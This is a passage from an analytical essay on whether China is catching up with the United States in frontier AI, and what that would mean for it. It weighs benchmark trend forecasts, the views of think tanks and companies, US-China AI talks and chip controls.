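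Amodei has a partial answer to Qian. The required lead depends on how long the safety work will take, and nobody knows that yet. Measuring the lead is also hard. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead in, and for how long. The choice matters because GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, and hacking is the skill that worries Amodei most in the Hugging Face incident. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, doubted that anyone can measure the frontier well enough to pace it.

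Qian's argument is weaker against people whose fear isn't about the frontier. They may worry that criminals will misuse an open model, or that an army will use an adequate one, even if China isn't ahead. But an American slowdown would do little to increase those dangers, because the models already exist.

### Whether China would slow down too

Amodei's rule assumes that Chinese companies would keep their present speed if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, disputes this. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. They learn from American models and can buy training data and environments for much less a few months after American companies have bought them. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind without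 these advantages.

On this view, the United States loses little by delaying the release of new models. If American companies held each model back for six more months to test it, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from it.

Limiting American compute would shorten the American lead by less than might be expected. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress that 16 times as much compute is worth about 13 months. That is four doublings, each worth a little over three months. On that estimate, American companies would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their compute, and six or seven months if they gave up three-quarters.

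These numbers depend on how much Chinese laboratories gain from following. If their own engineers and designs explain much of the difference between seven and 13 months, they would keep more of their speed, and the outcome would be closer to what Amodei fears. But even a laboratory working at full speed without learning from others is unlikely to overtake a slower rival if it has a sixteenth of the rival's compute. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without first needing a deal with China.

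### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in 2024, under President Biden and before R1, so Chinese progress in 2025 and 2026 did not prompt them. Trump and Xi Jinping revived the talks in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

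Trump made clear that the agreement did not include slowing down. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the American side. On November 10, he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

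Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement. Biden and Xi had already reached a narrower agreement in 2024, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27.

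Chinese models probably influenced the choice of partner, because an alert channel is useful only with a country whose models could cause a serious incident. But the talks don't commit either side to slow its development, and officials are running them through the same channel as the trade negotiations. The talks are a precaution between two rivals, and don't show that Washington thinks China has caught up.

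### Beijing's response

Chinese officials rejected Amodei's plan within days. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state newspaper China Daily described the plan as a response to Chinese competition, meant to blunt China's advance.

That is partly true. Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, as a Tsinghua University researcher told the state-run Global Times. Amodei was also asking for stricter chip controls before the incident that he said had changed his mind. Anthropic had published a paper calling for them in May, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that Amodei had made a similar argument in January 2025. But a wish to hold back China doesn't explain why Anthropic would let outside evaluators into its offices.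 The safety proposals look like a response to the events of the summer, while the China proposals seem to be existing policy with a new justification.

Beijing does not dismiss the risks of AI, but it objects to a plan that China had no part in drafting. Two Chinese regulators have said that developers must monitor AI because it may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, Yicai reported.

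Self-reliance was Chinese policy long before R1. The clearest sign that Beijing has become more confident is its advice to companies not to buy the H200, a good chip that Washington was willing to sell. But Chinese laboratories kept renting better chips abroad, so the policy set them back less than it appeared to.

China's commerce ministry behaved as though American chip controls still mattered, even though China Daily cites DeepSeek and Kimi K3 as proof that they have failed. In November the ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest American restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that stopping further controls was "very important for China", and that Beijing would do better to negotiate before the December summit in Miami than to restrict rare earths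 again.

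## Weighing what the experts expect

How long American companies could slow down without falling behind depends on how their lead changes. Many forecasts of the lead simply extend a line through past test scores. Enough time has passed since CAISI's DeepSeek report in May to test this method.

### From a lag to a date

CAISI wrote on May 1, 2026, that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on April 23, scored 1260 on CAISI's scale. CAISI published no forecast, but if the lag stays at eight months, a Chinese model will reach that score in late December.

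The same figures also give a date based on the rate of progress. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, 460 points short of 1260. American laboratories had gained the same number of points in eight and a half months, or about 54 a month. At that pace a Chinese model would reach 1260 in early January 2027. The two dates agree because both calculations assume that Chinese laboratories will progress as fast as American laboratories did.

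Small changes in that assumption shift the date by months. At 40 points a month the Chinese model would arrive in April 2027, and at 70 it would arrive in November 2026. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell to six months in July, which would put the date at October 23, 2026. CAISI's figures alone are therefore consistent with any date from October 2026 to April 2027.

### What Chinese models have scored since

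GPT-5.5 has results on several scales, so we can check when a Chinese model reached its level on each.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Best comparable Chinese result | Date of the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | 55 | Kimi K3: 57 | July 16 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 41% | GLM-5.3: 54% | August 18 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | about 158 | Kimi K3: about 155.5 | July 16 |
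| CAISI's overall scale | 1260 | GLM-5.2: about level with GPT-5.2 | June 13 |

On the first measure, the forecast was five months too late. Artificial Analysis described K3 as comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 less than three months after GPT-5.5 came out. On hacking, GLM-5.3 took about four months. Its 54% figure comes from Z.ai itself, but Anthropic's tests broadly support it.

K3 fell short of GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index, although the top of its estimated range just reaches that level. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 11 points higher than K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, so it has very likely passed GPT-5.5 on Epoch's scale too. CAISI does not appear to have published an overall score for K3, GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro, so we can't yet check this on its scale. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on October 23, the exact date a six-month lag predicts. The exact match is partly luck, but six months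 has so far been a better guess than eight.

K3.1 Pro also did better than the forecast required. According to Franzen, it passed GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than GPT-5.5, on the Artificial Analysis index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts its score in early December at 46 to 47, which is 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, compared with 3 points in October. The change comes partly from new American models and partly from a new version of the index. GLM-5.3, which scored 60 in August, now scores 32 on its Artificial Analysis page.

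Some tests show a much larger gap. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page also lists results for sudo L7, a set of 60 tasks that require a senior engineer's judgement, such as spotting hidden risks or deciding that technically correct code shouldn't ship. K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, against 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra. However, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, so low scores on this test aren't limited to Chinese models.

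### Trend lines that disagree

In July, scaling01 fitted trend lines to two indexes and got opposite forecasts. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February. On Epoch's index, the trend lines never cross, because Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot.

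The choice of tests is a more likely explanation than the Artificial Analysis index's upper limit of 100, which slows the gains of laboratories near the top. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up more than half of that index, and the leading Chinese laboratories still improved faster after scaling01 corrected for the limit. Anthropic's rate on Epoch's index is also uncertain because it depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview. Without that model, the rate falls to 18.1 points a year, still higher than any Chinese laboratory's.

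Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis offered a rival forecast on August 21. They divided the history of language models into three eras, each started by a new kind of American model, and measured how long open models took to match that model. They found that the time halves with each era.

- In the first era, Meta's Llama 3.1 matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after that model's release.
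- In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after eight and a half months.
- In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

If the pattern held, open models would need only two and a half months to catch up in the next era. But three points are weak evidence of a trend, and the first measures how quickly an American company caught up. The third depends on which model is taken to have started the agent era. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on its tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, about 70% of the reasoning-era figure rather than half.

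SemiAnalysis doesn't treat its scores as conclusive. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on its combined score, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for daily work. SemiAnalysis also answers the objection that American companies now look slower because they spend longer on safety testing. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training it, while Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after Mythos probably finished training.

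The least careful forecasts compare opposite ends of two estimated ranges. After the UK AISI study of hacking in July, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, technology chief of the company AiEnsured, said that "What took 10 months now takes four" and that soon there would be no gap, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The study had put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in 2026, so Padmanabhuni was comparing the top of the first range with the bottom of the second. The midpoint fell from eight months to five and a half, a much slower decline, and these estimates cover only hacking.

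The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard by October 2026. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* made the forecast more useful by setting conditions in advance. The laboratory had to take first place on a broad ranking, such as Arena's overall board or the Artificial Analysis index, and keep its lead through routine updates. A win on one kind of task would not count. K3 led Arena's front-end coding ranking in July but only tied for first in Arena's general text ranking, and K3.1 Pro came close to the top of the Artificial Analysis index without reaching it, so the prediction narrowly failed by its own conditions.

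### Disagreements about how close the models are now

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made the boldest claim in a July report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The report argued that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera* reports that he put the new gap at a few weeks but accepted that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still led.

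Fedasiuk's figure of a few weeks is right if one counts from the release of American models with similar scores on the Artificial Analysis index, but it describes the work K3 does best and is wrong for mathematics. K3 solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. K3 was also far behind on hacking.

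Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, revised his estimate more modestly. He wrote that the debate before K3 had been over a gap of six to nine months, and that K3 cut this to "say 3-5 months". That is close to scaling01's estimate of four to five months, based on Epoch's index. Lambert cautioned that K3 might have narrowed the gap between open and closed models, or the one between China and America. The two are hard to tell apart while the best Chinese models are open.

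In September Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told The Korea Times, "The gap between U.S. and Chinese models is narrow and fragile." The best argument for her view is that the rankings keep changing. K3 fell from third place to ninth in about two months, and then K3.1 Pro brought Moonshot back near the top. When one release can move a country that far, neither side can rely on its position. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute gave a reason to expect more such changes. Washington has concentrated on controlling what goes into AI, especially chips, but she said it may also have to treat what models produce as "a form of technology transfer".

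Sacks's word "fragile" would fit whether China catches up or loses its suppliers and falls back. "Narrow" is easier to test. The gap would no longer be narrow if each of the next two or three Chinese flagship models arrived further behind than the one before on several indexes.

Zilan Qian thinks the evidence, especially Epoch's index, already points the other way. Writing after K3 came out, Qian blames three mistakes for the belief that China is catching up: treating ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities, and a few examples as the whole picture.

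Data illustrates the second mistake. Qian argues that China's population of 1.4 billion and extensive surveillance do not give it the advantage in training data that people assume. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, so laboratories in both countries pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. The later stages of training need specialised data, which Chinese laboratories still buy. She cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026, so raw data matters less each year.

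She makes similar arguments about electricity, since industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and about talent, since DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. The staffing gap supports her case less than it seems to, because a laboratory that stays within a year of its rival with a twentieth of the people is doing something well. Moonshot is also small, and The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* puts it at only about 300 employees.

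The weakest part of Qian's case is that it relies on one index. Chinese models have never led Epoch's index, but they have come within weeks of the leaders on another widely used index and within about four months on hacking, the skill most relevant to security. Her claim would fail if Chinese models reached the top of Epoch's index, or if their lag there fell below about three months for several releases in a row.

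### Estimates from people with something to sell

Company heads know more than outsiders about their own unreleased models, but their estimates also serve their business. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei of Anthropic said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, and notes that Moonshot released K3 ten weeks later. That comparison is misleading because K3 was far behind the best American models in the hacking tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran.

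GLM-5.3 is the better test of Amodei's estimate. CAISI put it about four months behind in September, which is outside his range, while Epoch's estimate of six to seven months and the eight months suggested by Irregular's attack scenarios are inside it. His interests could push him either way, since a long lead makes his plan to slow down look feasible and a short one strengthens his case for chip controls.

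The companies' views on open models follow their interests more closely. Inc. Russia reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Google support open models, while Anthropic wants strict regulation. Nvidia can profit from open models, and so can Microsoft and Google, which rent out the computers that run them. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, took K3 as proof that America should not regulate heavily, a position he already held.

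Statements against the speaker's own interest are more informative. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on strategy at OpenAI, called K3 a genuinely capable model, NDTV reported. DeepSeek and Moonshot also spoke against their own interest when they admitted that V4 and K3 trailed the best American models.

Moonshot's claims have grown since then. In July it said K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, according to Gordon (2026). In October it said, based on internal tests, that K3.1 Pro performed at the level of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on office tasks. But it also said K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models at finding security flaws, because it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. If Moonshot did this, a low hacking score for K3.1 Pro doesn't show what the company could build, and future estimates of the hacking lag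 will have to allow for that.

Neither company has published a forecast of when it will pass the Americans. DeepSeek calls AGI its "ultimate goal" but sets no date for reaching it, so events in 2027 can't prove the company wrong.

### Disagreements about what winning means

Some experts accept that America leads but think the lead is the wrong thing to measure. Michael Horowitz made this case for the Council on Foreign Relations in April, arguing that countries gain economic or military power from AI by putting good-enough systems to work quickly and widely. A government in a poorer country is choosing among the tools it can afford, not between two American flagships.

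Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also warned about influence, as Prime's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* summarised on November 19. China has promoted cheap models across the developing world and presented itself as the champion of countries left out by the West's stricter approach. According to Remler, censorship and political bias can persist even when users run a model on local machines, and may affect the code it writes. He mainly fears that switching away from Chinese models will get harder with time, so America could keep the best technology and still lose influence over much of the world.

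Remler's argument depends on customers getting locked in. The evidence so far suggests that developers are not, since they switch models on marketplaces within weeks. Governments may be, because they buy slowly and rarely retrain staff. His claim would look much stronger if ministries using Qwen or DeepSeek kept them after an equally cheap American model became available, and weaker if Nvidia's or Amazon's open models quickly displaced Chinese ones.

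Beijing could also weaken the argument by restricting exports. Since October 16, Chinese companies have had to register exports of some AI technologies, including models with open weights, according to Inc. Russia. The rule doesn't apply to weights that companies had already published, such as K3's, or to models that foreigners use only through a developer's service. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so registration has not stopped open releases. But the government could refuse to approve a future export, and foreign customers would then have to rely on older weights.

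Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who also writes the ChinAI newsletter, makes the historical case for paying attention to how widely a technology spreads. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compared past industrial revolutions and argued that countries rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies than by leading in the newest industry. Japan's strength in electronics, for example, did not let it overtake the United States. Ding attributes much of the difference between countries to how many ordinary engineers can apply a technology.

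Ding's argument does not imply that China is winning, since he has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. His theory is also about adoption inside a country, whereas Remler and Horowitz worry about whose models foreigners use. These two concerns can lead to opposite judgments of the same event. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, halved its AI spending by moving to Kimi and GLM, according to its chief executive. Remler would count that as Chinese influence, but on Ding's theory it benefits the United States by making an American company more productive.

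People who agree that use matters can also disagree about whether to measure it by queries or by spending. One AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same article, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. If the investor is right and the price difference is fiftyfold, OpenAI and Anthropic would get $250 for every $95 that customers spend on open models, or 72% of the total. If the difference is tenfold, they would get 34%. The investor's forecast could therefore come true whether or not OpenAI and Anthropic lose most of their market.

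In November Gul proposed a third meaning. He thinks there may never be one Chinese company that beats the American leaders at everything. Different companies would each lead in something, as ByteDance has in video, and would keep surprising rivals that weren't watching them.

Gul's claim is hard to disprove because, with dozens of developers and hundreds of benchmarks, some Chinese model will nearly always be first at something. Testing it requires a list of fields chosen in advance, such as coding, video, customer service and scientific research. He would have a strong case if Chinese companies led several of them a year later, by spending as well as by test scores, but not if they led only in video.

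### Disagreements about the next two years

Chris McGuire, a colleague of Horowitz at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in April that the lead might be widening. American companies have more compute, and they were starting to use AI to develop their next models faster. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both announced that month, showed large gains over their predecessors. McGuire added that if Washington closed the remaining loopholes in its controls, the lead could be "measured in years, not months".

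This kind of acceleration would be hard to see in the usual figures. Suppose Chinese models start 8 points behind on Epoch's index, which is seven months at the American pace of 14 points a year. American companies then speed up to 25 points a year, scaling01's figure for Anthropic, while Chinese laboratories continue at 14. After a year the gap is 19 points. American models passed the Chinese level nine months earlier, so the measured lag has grown from seven months to nine, a change that could easily be noise. But at their own pace the Chinese laboratories would need 16 months to reach the current American level, up from seven. That catch-up time is therefore a better test of McGuire's claim than the measured lag.

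It gives him some support. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, 18.5 points above K3's preliminary score in July. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, a Chinese model would reach 174 in mid-November 2027. At Z.ai's faster pace, it would do so in early September. If we start instead from K3.1 Pro, with a guessed score of 160, the date is late October. These dates fall ten to 12 months after Fable 5.2 came out, a longer lag than the six to eight months that the usual measure shows.

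The lag at release has shrunk, which counts against McGuire's forecast. K3 came out less than three months after his article, and CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six. AI may also speed up Chinese research. scaling01 found that K3 matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Laboratories need such code to try out new designs, and Chinese laboratories need it more because they have fewer chips.

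Forecasters have gone wrong before by relying on compute. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis wrote about a week before K3 came out that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". By late August the firm was saying that K3 could do many of the jobs that had made Anthropic rich, and forecasting that catch-up times would keep getting shorter. The two positions are compatible, since a laboratory can match a released model without matching the next one, but the firm's emphasis changed completely.

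November's rule on rented chips moved the debate back toward compute. Kyle Chan told VOA in early December that he expects the gap to widen in the near term, and McGuire also expects it to widen. But McGuire expects tighter controls to produce a lasting lead, while Chan thinks China's industry could come out of the change less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. ChinaTalk estimates a six-month delay, well short of McGuire's "years".

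Paul Triolo narrows the question to two things outsiders may be able to observe in 2027: how much computing power developers can still get from the Nvidia chips they already have, and whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through a long training job. Z.ai and DeepSeek are both working with Huawei on the latter, and Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training.

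Chan's test, a leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips, would show whether he or McGuire is right about the longer run. The result would be convincing only if the developer named its hardware and outside testers confirmed the scores. DeepSeek named its chips in the V3 paper but left them out of the V4 paper, as McGuire noted, and a laboratory that used smuggled chips has a strong reason to do the same. If such a model came within six months of the American frontier, McGuire's forecast of a lead measured in years would look very doubtful. If by the end of 2027 Chinese laboratories have only upgraded models they first trained on Nvidia chips, McGuire's view will be the better supported one.
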